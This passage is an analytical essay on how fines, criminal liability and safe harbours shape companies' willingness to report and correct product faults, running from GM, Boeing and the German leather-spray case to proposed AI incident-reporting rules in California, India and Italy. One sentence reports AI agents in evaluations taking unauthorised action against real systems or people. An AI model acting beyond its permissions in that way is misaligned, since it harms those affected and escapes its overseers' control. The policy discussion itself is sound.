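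In 2000 Congress set the maximum fine for a related series of violations at $15 million, and by the time of the recall it had raised the limit to $35 million. GM paid the full $35 million in May 2014, admitted that it had missed the deadline and agreed to monthly meetings with NHTSA for a year. With annual revenue of over $150 billion, GM took in $35 million about every two hours. By that May its recalls that year had cost an estimated $1.7 billion, so a company that cared only about money would have paid the fine to avoid the repairs.

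Toyota also calculated that it had saved more by limiting a recall than the maximum fine, then about $16 million. An internal presentation listed as one of its "wins" a $100 million saving from negotiating a limited recall of floor mats. In 2015 Congress tripled the limit on fines from $35 million to $105 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised it above $130 million, which is still less than a day's revenue for a company of GM's size.

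### The crime that prosecutors couldn't charge

Prosecutors noted in the statement of facts that Congress had created no criminal penalty for failing to report a defect on time. They instead charged GM with concealing material facts from a regulator and with wire fraud. Much of their case rested on GM's own statements. Its staff had given NHTSA presentations about how promptly the company dealt with safety problems, and its dealers had sold about 800 used cars that had the faulty switch but came with a GM certificate covering the ignition system.

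GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, about 26 times the civil fine, and to accept an independent monitor. In return, the prosecutors deferred the charges for three years. They credited GM with a thorough internal investigation, extensive cooperation and a compensation programme, all of which came after the recall. They charged no employees. Courthouse News reported that the chief prosecutor, Preet Bharara, told reporters his office applied the laws "as we find them".

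A company that had told the regulator nothing would have been harder to prosecute. This is a drawback of relying on fraud law, which threatens silent companies less clearly than those that mislead the regulator.

One criminal provision, 49 U.S.C. 30170, does deal specifically with vehicle safety reports. Congress created it in the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act of 2000, after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. It allows up to 15 years in prison for someone who makes false statements or conceals facts in required reports. The person must have specifically intended to mislead the government about a defect that had caused death or serious injury. The Attorney General can bring a case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks for one.

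It includes a safe harbour with two conditions. At the time of the violation, the person must not have known that it would result in an accident causing death or serious injury. The person must also correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time, which NHTSA's regulations set at 30 days.

This offers little to the people whose information would be most valuable. An employee who already knows that the defect will kill someone can't use it, and one who comes forward after six months is too late. It also doesn't protect anyone from the more general charges that prosecutors used against GM. The offence is just as narrow, because it covers the information that carmakers must supply to NHTSA, such as reports of deaths and injuries, but not the separate duty to declare a defect. The TREAD Act therefore gives carmakers and their employees some encouragement to correct a bad report quickly,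 but hardly any to start a late recall.

### Prison for failing to report: the Gree dehumidifiers

The law on household products does make late reporting a crime. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a substantial hazard, and anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can go to prison for up to five years. Until 2008, prosecutors could act only if the offender continued the violation after receiving a notice of noncompliance from the Commission. This resembled an *order-first rule*, under which a company can be punished only after it fails to make a correction that an authority has ordered. Congress removed the notice requirement, so the first concealment can now be a crime.

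Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, made dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. Simon Chu and Charley Loh ran the companies that distributed them in the United States. According to prosecutors, the two men knew of the danger by September 2012 but didn't report it for at least six months, while sales continued. The recall of more than two million dehumidifiers came in September 2013. Gree companies paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016 and agreed to a criminal settlement of $91 million in 2021.

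In November 2023 a jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report the hazard and of conspiring to defraud the government, but acquitted them of wire fraud. They were the first individuals convicted under this law for failing to report. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38.

Their crime was delaying their report, not selling a dehumidifier that turned out to be dangerous, so reporting on the first day would have removed the risk of prison under this law. But the law does not guarantee a lighter penalty for a manager who is already late and then reports. The sentences also came nearly 12 years after the recall, so they can influence only other companies, and only if managers there believe they could be punished similarly.

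### What makes companies recall sooner

GM began recalling cars rapidly after the scandal broke. By June 18, 2014, it had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles worldwide. One involved the 2006 Chevrolet Impala. A GM employee had driven one home in 2005, hit a pothole and lost power with another car close behind her. She reported a serious safety problem and wrote, "I am thinking big recall". GM announced the Impala recall almost nine years later, two days before the hearing.

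Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, compared with about 22 million the year before, and more than 50 million in each of the next two years. The number of recalls rose much less, from a little over 600 in 2013 to about 800 in 2014, because much of the increase in vehicles came from a few very large recalls, including GM's and those for Takata's exploding airbags. In 2017, the first full year with the higher maximum fine, the total fell to about 30 million vehicles. These totals evidently reflect particular scandals more than the size of the fine.

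Even at GM, it is impossible to say which pressure worked, because within a few months the company faced the fine, a criminal investigation, congressional hearings, lawsuits and bad publicity. It also added 35 safety investigators, encouraged employees to report problems and began to treat stalling as a safety issue. But it dismissed 15 employees, which may have discouraged reporting. Diana DeGette, a member of the House committee, said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals had made staff more afraid of losing their jobs.

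Statistical research has found several influences on when companies issue recalls, but the main studies don't isolate the effect of legal penalties. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022) examined 3,117 recalls by six large carmakers between 1966 and 2013. They found that 73% of the recalls came in clusters, and that the company that started a cluster had a fall in share price up to 67% larger than the companies that followed. A company that fears bad publicity therefore has a reason to wait for a competitor to issue a recall first. Shared suppliers or a burst of attention from regulators might also produce clusters, so clustering alone doesn't prove that companies wait deliberately.

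Differences inside companies also affect how quickly they recall products. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on their boards carried out the most serious recalls 28 days sooner, taking about 35% less time. All these companies answered to the same regulator, so the legal penalties can't easily explain the gap. But the companies that appointed women may have differed in other ways that made them quicker.

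Studies differ on whether the stock market favors early recalls. In *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, a study of American car recalls, Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that the market punished delay, yet companies took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that, in 153 recalls of consumer products, share prices fell further when companies acted proactively than when they waited. Investors may take an early recall as a sign that the hazard is especially serious. If so, a manager who wants to protect the share price can't be sure that acting promptly will help.

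The 2015 increase in the maximum fine applied to every carmaker at once, in the middle of the Takata recalls, so researchers can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of publicity. Household products might offer a better test, because their maximum fine rose from under $2 million to $15 million in 2009 while the limit for carmakers barely changed. A study could compare how reporting times changed in the two industries. But the law that raised the fine also strengthened the criminal penalties and created a public database of complaints, so it would be hard to tell whether companies were responding to the fine, the threat of prison or the greater chance of discovery.

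## Lower penalties for those who report: aviation and environmental rules

American recall law mainly penalizes companies that report late. Aviation regulators have also tried rewarding people who report early, partly because of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too soon on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

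### Telling NASA instead of the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes safety rules and punishes pilots who break them. It started a reporting programme in April 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to another organisation, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA since August 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can use it.

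Each report has a strip with the sender's name. NASA stamps the date on the strip, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. It then tells the FAA about urgent hazards. The FAA promises not to ask for the original reports, and a regulation stops it from using them to punish anyone.

The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not suggest that she is unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

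The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA leaves the sender's name on these reports and advises people not to submit them.

A pilot therefore loses nothing by reporting an honest mistake and gains protection if the FAA discovers it. This is more generous than the reduced fine in the earlier model. It is probably safe with pilots, because they are on the plane and so have a strong reason to be careful. A software company's managers don't share their users' danger in the same way.

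In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues credit the system with significantly improving aviation's safety culture, citing a report by Linda Connell, who directed the system at NASA. Voluntary reports can reveal previously unknown hazards, but not how many hazards people noticed but didn't report.

### Companies have to stop the violation first

The FAA offers companies a separate arrangement with stricter terms. Under its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), an airline or manufacturer that discloses an inadvertent violation receives a letter of correction instead of a fine. The company must normally tell the FAA within 24 hours of finding the violation, and before the FAA learns of it elsewhere. It must also stop the violation immediately, agree on a lasting fix and a timetable, and check that the fix worked. Airlines have ten working days to send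 a written report.

The Southwest Airlines case shows why the duty to stop matters. In March 2007 the airline disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 planes. The FAA later alleged that Southwest then flew the planes for another nine days, on 1,451 flights, and that an FAA supervisor knew. Six of the planes had cracks. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. Disclosure had revealed the fault quickly, but the danger continued because the supervisor treated the disclosure as sufficient.

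The programme usually excludes companies that come forward after an accident or once an investigation has begun. It also excludes those that have missed a legal deadline for reporting a defect.

### When a criminal investigation silences witnesses

To prevent future accidents, investigators need people to describe their own mistakes, so international rules separate safety investigation from blame. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-supported safety group, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization as stating that "it is not the purpose of an investigation to apportion blame or liability." American law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in lawsuits for damages, but it doesn't stop prosecutors from opening their own investigation at the same time.

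They did so in June 1999, after a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and the resulting fire killed two boys and a young man. NTSB chairman Jim Hall complained that the criminal inquiry had stalled his agency's work, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Investigations continue on Olympic pipeline gasoline spill*. His investigators had been unable to run destructive tests on the ruptured pipe, and key employees had declined to talk. More than a year later, NTSB managing director Daniel Campbell said investigators still hadn't interviewed most of the key people operating the pipeline, according to the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000).

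In October 2002 the NTSB (2002) nevertheless determined the cause. A construction crew had damaged the pipe, and the pipeline company had inadequately inspected the crew's work. Gouges in the metal could help to establish this without testimony. But the computer system controlling the pipeline had also stopped responding, and a controller had restarted the line without realising that it had burst. To understand that part, investigators needed to know what the controllers had seen and believed. Testimony from an AI company's staff might be just as important in explaining why a model misbehaved.

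Most of the witnesses at the House hearing represented airlines, pilots or repair companies, groups with an interest in fewer prosecutions. Guy Lewis, the chief federal prosecutor in Miami, denied that his office was criminalising accidents. It had prosecuted SabreTech, a maintenance company involved in the 1996 ValuJet crash, but he said it had waited until the NTSB finished its investigation. He agreed that prosecution should be the exception and said his office concentrated on people who lied to the authorities, destroyed evidence or repeatedly broke the law.

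Campbell argued that letting the safety investigation go first does little harm, because signs of deliberate crime rarely emerge until that investigation is well under way. He conceded that the delay might cause evidence of a crime to be lost. The repair companies' representative suggested barring prosecutors from using witnesses' statements to the NTSB against them, unless the witnesses lied. Under a similar proposal from the airlines, prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently.

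The best-known evidence that prosecution reduces routine reporting comes from the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines plane abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers. According to Julian Moxon, an aviation journalist, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the case for a 50% fall in incident reports, although the court imposed no punishment. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, says that reports "tumbled" after the controllers' convictions in 2002. The accounts leave the timing of the fall unclear, and neither compares the Dutch figures with those of a country that had no prosecution. Still, it would be hard to explain a 50% fall by fewer incidents alone.

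The Dutch later limited prosecutors' access to incident reports. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Decision* (2023) explains that prosecutors don't generally see the reports. The bureau that analyses them refers a case only if it suspects intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors can then investigate whether the suspicion is justified.

FlightGlobal describes a doctoral study by two Cypriot lawyers who found that the threat of prosecution discourages reporting and leads people involved in accidents to stay silent. They also found that courts were increasingly using information given to safety investigators. This practice may be the greater danger for a reporting system, because people have little reason to trust a promise of confidentiality that a court can later override.

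### The Boeing 737 MAX

Authorities grounded the 737 MAX before they had established what was wrong with it. The plane had flight-control software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. A false sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and again on one in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA justified the grounding by citing similarities between the two flights. Ethiopian investigators didn't publish their final report until December 2022.

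When it ended the grounding in November 2020, the FAA required wiring changes, additional pilot training and new software that compared readings from two sensors. Each grounded plane also needed a sensor test and a trial flight before it could carry passengers.

The criminal settlement followed seven weeks later, in January 2021, when Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

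The criminal investigation had begun by March 2019, so it overlapped with the repair of the 737 MAX. Prosecutors complained that Boeing had frustrated their investigation for the first six months. In Bellingham, a similar reluctance to talk had held up the safety investigation. But once the 737 MAX was grounded, delaying the repair no longer endangered passengers, and it was very expensive for Boeing. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, over 70 times the eventual fine, so it had a strong financial reason to finish the repair quickly, whatever its lawyers feared from prosecutors.

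Before the crashes, Boeing concealed important information about MCAS. In 2016 one of its technical pilots learned that engineers had extended the software to work at much lower speeds than the FAA's training specialists had understood. Boeing admitted that he and a colleague deceived those specialists, who then left MCAS out of their report on pilot training. As a result, airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too. Prosecutors charged only one of the two men, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

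Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the new one without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. A safe harbour would not have removed that motive, because Boeing was protecting sales and had little reason at that stage to think about a fine. A regulator that relies on a company's own account needs an independent way to check it, especially when the truth would make the product harder to sell.

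Boeing also put off a patch. In 2017 its engineers found that a light meant to warn when the sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes. The company decided that this didn't affect safety, scheduled the fix for a 2020 software update and told the FAA only after the first crash. As with General Motors' ignition switch, employees of the company that would have to fix the fault decided whether it was dangerous.

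### The nine conditions of the environmental audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies lower fines for reporting their own violations since 1995. It revised the policy in 2000, extending the deadline for disclosure from 10 days to 21. A company must meet nine conditions to receive the full benefit.

| Condition | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance |
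| Voluntary discovery | It was not already under a legal duty to do the monitoring that revealed the violation |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independence | It came forward before an inspection, lawsuit or whistleblower was likely to expose the violation |
| Correction | It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, normally within 60 days of discovery |
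| Prevention | It took steps to prevent another violation |
| No repetition | It had no similar violation at the site within three years, and no pattern of them across its sites within five |
| Limited harm | The violation caused no serious harm, created no imminent danger and broke no existing order or agreement |
| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information it needed |

A company that meets all nine conditions pays no punitive fine, and one that meets all but the first gets a 75% reduction. The EPA also won't recommend prosecuting a company that discloses in good faith, unless its managers knowingly took part in the violation or its culture encouraged concealment. Individual employees may still face prosecution.

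The EPA can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. If a factory saved money by installing a required filter two years late, it has to hand over the savings even when it owes no fine. Otherwise, companies could profit by ignoring a rule and confessing later.

The 21 days begin when anyone working for the company has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. Under a rule like this, the time limit for General Motors would have started when an engineer discovered the problem instead of when senior managers made a decision.

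The condition on harm matters for AI because it excludes the worst cases. A company whose product has already seriously injured someone can't use the policy, just as a pilot can't use the ASRS after an accident. Both schemes encourage people to report faults before anyone gets hurt, but do little to persuade an operator to come forward afterwards, when correction may be most urgent and the operator has most to fear.

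### Who reports, and whether they improve

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed possible violations at more than 2,700 sites, according to the EPA. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel investigated what led companies to disclose, combining records of disclosures under the policy with records of inspections and enforcement at industrial sites. Companies were more likely to report violations at sites where regulators had recently inspected or taken enforcement action. They were also more likely to report where the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed. Leniency and the risk of discovery thus seem to work together, as the earlier model predicts. However, regulators don't choose sites for inspection at random, so some of the link between inspections and reporting may arise because inspected sites had more violations to report.

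In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared sites that had reported their own violations with similar sites that hadn't, before and after the disclosure. The sites that reported went on to comply better and improved their environmental performance, while regulators inspected them less. A company that had already decided to improve might also be more willing to report violations, so the study can't show that reporting caused the improvement. It does suggest that it was reasonable for regulators to trust these companies a little more.

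Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) followed industrial sites regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor compliance records.

Critics object that companies confess to trivial breaches and keep quiet about serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico found some support for this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, which compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA had found itself. The disclosed ones were more likely to involve paperwork than pollution. But the study couldn't include violations that nobody disclosed or discovered, so companies may have fixed their serious problems quietly or had few to report.

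Confessing to minor violations could do harm if it keeps inspectors away. Stafford, in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), found that American sites handling hazardous waste were less likely to be inspected after disclosing a violation. The effect was larger for sites with poor records, which gives their operators a reason to confess to something small. Toffel and Short's results suggest that most companies didn't exploit this, but a regulator could reduce the risk by continuing to inspect some self-reporters at random.

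### Borrowing these rules for AI

Several proposals would extend this kind of protection to AI. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punishment if they report AI incidents promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. Reporting would be compulsory for a narrow group of severe incidents and voluntary for the rest. The EPA and the FAA both require companies to correct the fault, but this safe harbour doesn't explicitly do so. Without that condition, a developer could report a dangerous chatbot, avoid the fine and keep the chatbot running.

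They also compared 11 American reporting systems. The two main systems for reports about medicines protect doctors and others who report voluntarily, while manufacturers must report by law. This division could suit AI. Hospitals or software companies that use somebody else's model might be protected when they report its failures, while its developer would have to report the serious ones.

Experts advising California's governor recommended a similar mix in 2025. They proposed that developers and users report harms, initially under clear and fairly narrow criteria, and wanted the findings shared with agencies and companies able to act on them. They cited the ASRS as an example of confidential reporting. A California law passed that September requires developers to report critical safety incidents and sets fines for those that don't.

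Aviation's system depends heavily on reports of near misses, which AI law largely overlooks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the Californian and European Union rules that found no duty to report near misses. Such a duty could cover events like the 19 occasions, across ten test runs, when the UK's AI Security Institute recorded AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

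India has gone further than most countries in separating reports from penalties. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents without fear of punishment. In January 2025, a government committee had argued that the database should help to reduce harm and shouldn't begin as an enforcement tool. But the guidelines are voluntary and can't override existing law. India's cybersecurity agency already requires organisations to report attacks on AI systems within six hours, and failing to do so can lead to a year in prison. A company might also worry that its report would reach a regulator with the power to fine it. American pilots avoid this worry by reporting to NASA, which can't fine them.

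Other safe harbours would protect the people who examine AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company unhappy with an auditor's findings could sue, and that developers' terms of use can deter outside researchers from testing for faults. They propose protecting auditors and researchers from lawsuits and from losing access to the system if they follow agreed testing rules, disclose faults responsibly and don't misuse confidential information. Developers could promise much of this in their own contracts without waiting for a law.

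A discount on penalties reduces what a company pays when it admits a fault. Protecting auditors makes faults harder to hide, so it would help with a company like Boeing, which had commercial reasons to conceal what it knew. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about protecting developers who agree to an audit. They warn that giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

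## Making it a crime not to recall or correct: Germany, China and Italy

American prosecutors charged General Motors with fraud because Congress had created no crime of recalling a car too late. Germany had no special recall crime either, but in 1990 its highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, upheld the convictions of four managers who had failed to recall a leather spray that was making people ill. China and Italy have since created new crimes of failing to correct or secure a system. Criminal liability begins at a different moment in each country, which affects what an operator gains by finding, reporting or fixing a fault.

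### The leather spray

From late autumn 1980, a German maker of shoe and leather products received reports that its sprays had made customers ill. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), people suffered coughing, breathlessness, chills and fever, and doctors usually found fluid in their lungs. Some needed intensive care, though most soon recovered.

The company looked for a cause. It reversed a recent increase in silicone oil, then removed the oil, and in March 1981 went back to its former supplier of another ingredient. The reports continued, and in mid-April the company stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but it resumed within days because its chemists had found nothing.

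On May 12, 1981, the managing directors held a special meeting about the injuries. The head of the laboratory told them there was no reason for a recall because tests had shown no sign of toxicity. He suggested hiring an outside institute and improving the warnings on the cans. The directors agreed and decided to consider a recall only if further tests revealed a real defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. More people fell ill. The company began its recall 28 months after the meeting, on September 20, 1983, and only after the federal health office and the health ministry had intervened.

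A court in Mainz convicted two of these directors and the heads of two sales subsidiaries. It treated four injuries from before the meeting as negligent and 38 later ones as intentional, because by then the managers knew of the risk and accepted it. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences of 12 to 18 months and fined the fourth. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld all four convictions but acquitted the head of the laboratory of helping them.

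Nothing in the judgment suggests that the managers delayed because they feared prosecution. Like General Motors' staff, they were waiting for a complete explanation, but nobody had identified the harmful substance even by 1990.

### How the court derived a duty to recall

German law punishes people for failing to prevent harm only if they had a special duty to prevent it. The Bundesgerichtshof found that the managers had acquired this duty by selling sprays that endangered people who used them normally.

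The court held that the managers could be guilty even if they had not been careless when they sold the sprays. It was enough that the sprays created a danger the law disapproved of and that the managers culpably failed to avert it. On this reasoning, an operator that took every care before releasing a system could still be prosecuted for leaving it in use after learning that it injures people.

The court rejected the criminal law scholar Bernd Schünemann's argument that a company's duty ends when the goods leave its control. It reasoned that reports of injuries collect at the manufacturer, and that dealers and customers are more likely to act on the manufacturer's recall than on a stranger's warning. The court based the duty on the company's practical ability to influence what happened to the goods.

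The court also rejected the managers' reasons for waiting. They didn't need to know which ingredient was harmful, since the evidence, including animal tests, had ruled out other causes. Better labels on new cans couldn't protect people who bought the old ones. Preventing serious injuries mattered more than cost and reputation, especially as leather sprays made up only about 6–8% of the parent company's sales. The court left open whether a company would have to risk its survival to spare consumers a trivial harm.

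One director argued that he had no duty to recall the sprays as long as the health authorities thought other precautions were sufficient. The court held that a manufacturer must prevent the harm regardless of what the authorities consider necessary.

### When one vote would have changed nothing

The directors could order a recall only as a group, so each could argue that his own vote would have made no difference. This was a serious defence, because German law treats a failure to act as the cause of an injury only if acting would have prevented it.

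The court held that no director had to order the recall alone, but each had to do everything he reasonably could to obtain a joint decision, and none had tried. Because the directors had unanimously decided against a recall at the May meeting, they were joint offenders, each responsible for the others' inaction. The heads of the sales subsidiaries became joint offenders by adopting the decision afterwards, even though the trial court hadn't established that they attended the meeting.

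The court had no joint decision to rely on for the earlier injuries. It held that when several people's conduct together results in harm, each person's contribution is a cause. Otherwise every director could escape punishment by pointing to the others' equally wrongful inaction.

Under this rule, a manager at an AI company who argues for shutting down a dangerous model but is outvoted has a defence if she did all she could, while a manager who stays silent has none. Managers therefore have a reason to object and to have their objections recorded in the minutes, whereas General Motors' employees avoided taking notes.

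But the May meeting also marked the change from negligent to intentional injury. The managers were only fined for the negligent injuries, but most were sentenced to prison for the intentional ones. Directors who understood this might prefer not to hold such a meeting. Ignoring reports of injuries can itself be negligent, but they might be guilty of a lesser crime than if they had met.

### From leather spray to self-driving cars

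Germany has no special statute on criminal liability for products, so lawyers apply the general rules on injury and negligence to AI. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) concludes that a manufacturer must test its system before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. If a danger appears, the manufacturer must warn users, correct the system with an update and, if necessary, recall it. The book draws partly on earlier studies of automated driving, which had already applied the duties of monitoring, warning and recall to cars.

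Under the leather-spray reasoning, the duty to correct a fault should be stricter for most software than for sprays. An update can reach every user quickly and often cheaply, so an operator could rarely argue that the correction would cost too much. But a developer can't retrieve published model weights. The Bundesgerichtshof said that a manager who has left the company owes only what he can still contribute as an outsider. By the same logic, the developer might owe users a warning and a corrected version, but not a recall.

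It is harder to decide what an AI company should have foreseen. A system that keeps learning may become dangerous only after its release, and Kızılırmak argues that manufacturers shouldn't face criminal liability for harm they could neither foresee nor control. A manufacturer might still be negligent if it could reasonably have limited the system's learning before release and didn't. But Kızılırmak rejects this as a general rule, because the ability to adapt may be what makes the product useful.

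This leaves an operator some reason not to look for faults, since it can more easily deny having foreseen a fault if nobody looked for it. The duty to monitor reduces that advantage but, like the higher fine Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed, it requires outsiders to judge how hard the operator should have looked.

Causation may be harder to prove than it was in 1990. The trial court could exclude other explanations because dozens of people had fallen ill in the same way after using the same kind of product. A single crash may involve the software, a sensor, the road and another driver. Prosecutors would probably have an easier case against a company that ignored a long series of similar crashes, and a faster recall would also prevent the most harm in such cases.

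### China's order-first rule

Article 286-1 of China's Criminal Law, which took effect in 2015, applies to companies and people who provide online services. A provider commits the offence only if it neglects its legal duties to keep its service secure and refuses a regulator's order to correct this, and serious consequences follow. These consequences include the mass spread of illegal information, a serious leak of users' data and the loss of evidence in a criminal case.

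In 2019 China's highest court and highest prosecuting body issued an interpretation of the offence, and it came into force on November 1, according to the China Justice Observer (2019). Xinhua's *Clarified rules on handling online information crime to take effect* (2019) reports that one of its thresholds is a leak of more than 500 items of information about users' messages, location, credit or property. An offender faces up to three years in prison, a short period of detention or supervision in the community, and may also be fined.

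Under the interpretation, the regulator must give its order in writing. A court deciding whether a provider refused must consider whether the order had a legal basis, whether its demands and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to comply. An AI developer ordered to delete copies of a model that it no longer controls could therefore argue that it was unable to comply.

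Prosecutors seem to use the offence rarely, although there are no reliable public figures. A low number would be hard to interpret because providers may obey almost every order, regulators may seldom issue formal ones, or prosecutors may prefer other charges.

The article fits some AI harms better than others. A company that runs a chatbot online would probably count as a provider, and its chatbot could leak data or spread illegal material. A driverless car that runs people over is further from what the drafters had in mind. Still, a legislator could take the same approach to any AI system, with regulators first issuing an order and the operator facing punishment if it refuses.

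### Does an order-first rule make operators comply?

The argument for an order-first rule follows from the earlier model, in which a large fine for the original fault can make fixing it openly more expensive than staying silent. Under this rule the original fault isn't a crime, so finding, reporting or fixing it can't make an operator a criminal. Once the regulator has issued an order, managers gain nothing by hiding the fault, and they risk prison only if they refuse to correct it.

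That is a good reason to comply, but not always a sufficient one. In China, refusing is a crime only if serious consequences follow, so an operator can gamble that they won't. Suppose the penalty is $50 million, and refusing has a 20% chance of leading to both serious consequences and a conviction. Refusing then costs $10 million on average. The operator would carry out a $5 million fix, but would not withdraw a feature that earns it $20 million. Punishing refusal regardless of its consequences would remove this gamble.

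Other liabilities can discourage compliance. An operator that obeys the order may still face compensation claims and administrative fines for the original fault, and its correction may help prove that fault. It might instead spend months disputing whether the order was lawful and clear, particularly if the product is still profitable.

By itself, an order-first rule gives an operator no reason to act before it receives an order. If its managers know that a fault could kill someone, they can wait to see whether the regulator notices. Critics say such rules leave the first harm unpunished, but this is an exaggeration, because victims can sue and other penalties may apply.

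The rule therefore depends on an alert regulator, and the cases so far are not encouraging. The US vehicle safety regulator missed the defect in General Motors' ignition switches. The leather-spray company recalled its product after the health authorities intervened, so under an order-first rule its managers would probably have committed no crime, despite the 42 injuries. The similar rule that Congress dropped from household-product law in 2008 would have protected the distributors of the Gree dehumidifiers from prosecution until they received an official notice.

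A legislator could keep most of the benefit by punishing the original fault only if the operator disobeys an order to correct it, while requiring the operator to report dangers from the start. The operator could then report a fault without confessing to a crime, but would risk punishment for hiding it.

### Italy's crime of omitting a safeguard

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, instructed the government to create crimes of failing to adopt or update safety measures for AI systems. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) explains that these crimes were to cover the production, distribution and professional use of such systems, where the failure put people's lives or safety, or the security of the state, in concrete danger. Justice minister Carlo Nordio said the aim was to fill the gaps in protection that new technologies create, according to Teleborsa's *Decreto AI, via libera preliminare del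 Cdm* (2026).

The government has now done this through Legislative Decree 160 of September 9, 2026, which came into force on September 30 and added article 437-bis to the criminal code. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) sets out the article's four offences, which all concern systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk because of their sensitive uses.

The first offence is failing to adopt the required technical safeguards, or the measures that let people supervise the system, when designing, training, producing or marketing it. The penalty is one to five years in prison if this endangers people, and two to eight if it endangers the state. The second is tampering with a system, which carries two to six years or three to ten. The third covers the same omissions as the first when they result from gross negligence, which reduces the sentence by between a sixth and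 a third, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026). The fourth applies to professional users, whom the June draft had grouped with developers. The final text punishes them only if they deliberately omit human supervision.

The offence does not require anyone to be hurt. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls traffic lights. If its developer leaves out a required safeguard and this endangers drivers, the developer has committed the offence even if no cars collide.

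The mandate referred to updating safety measures, which would clearly have covered an operator that learns of a fault and doesn't patch it. The offences Mondaq lists refer only to adopting measures. A court might treat failing to issue a necessary patch as failing to adopt a measure, but an operator whose safeguards were adequate at release could dispute this.

None of the four offences, as Mondaq describes them, makes later correction a defence. Under Italy's general criminal law, however, a judge can reduce a sentence by up to a third if the offender acted voluntarily and effectively before trial to remove the dangerous consequences of the crime. The decree also makes companies liable for these offences, and under Italy's general rules on corporate liability, a company that repairs the damage before trial can have its fine cut by a third to a half.

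These discounts are probably too small to persuade guilty managers to come forward. The manager in the earlier example was three times as likely to be caught if she fixed a fault openly as if she hid it. With a third off her sentence, she could still expect to serve twice as long if she fixed it openly. The discount would have to exceed two-thirds before fixing it openly gave her the shorter expected sentence. If she can patch the system quietly, she may well do that instead.

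Article 437-bis requires at least gross negligence, which limits the problem. A developer that made an ordinary mistake can admit it without fear of prosecution under the article. The developers who behaved worst still have an incentive to hide their faults, and their systems may be the ones that most need correcting.

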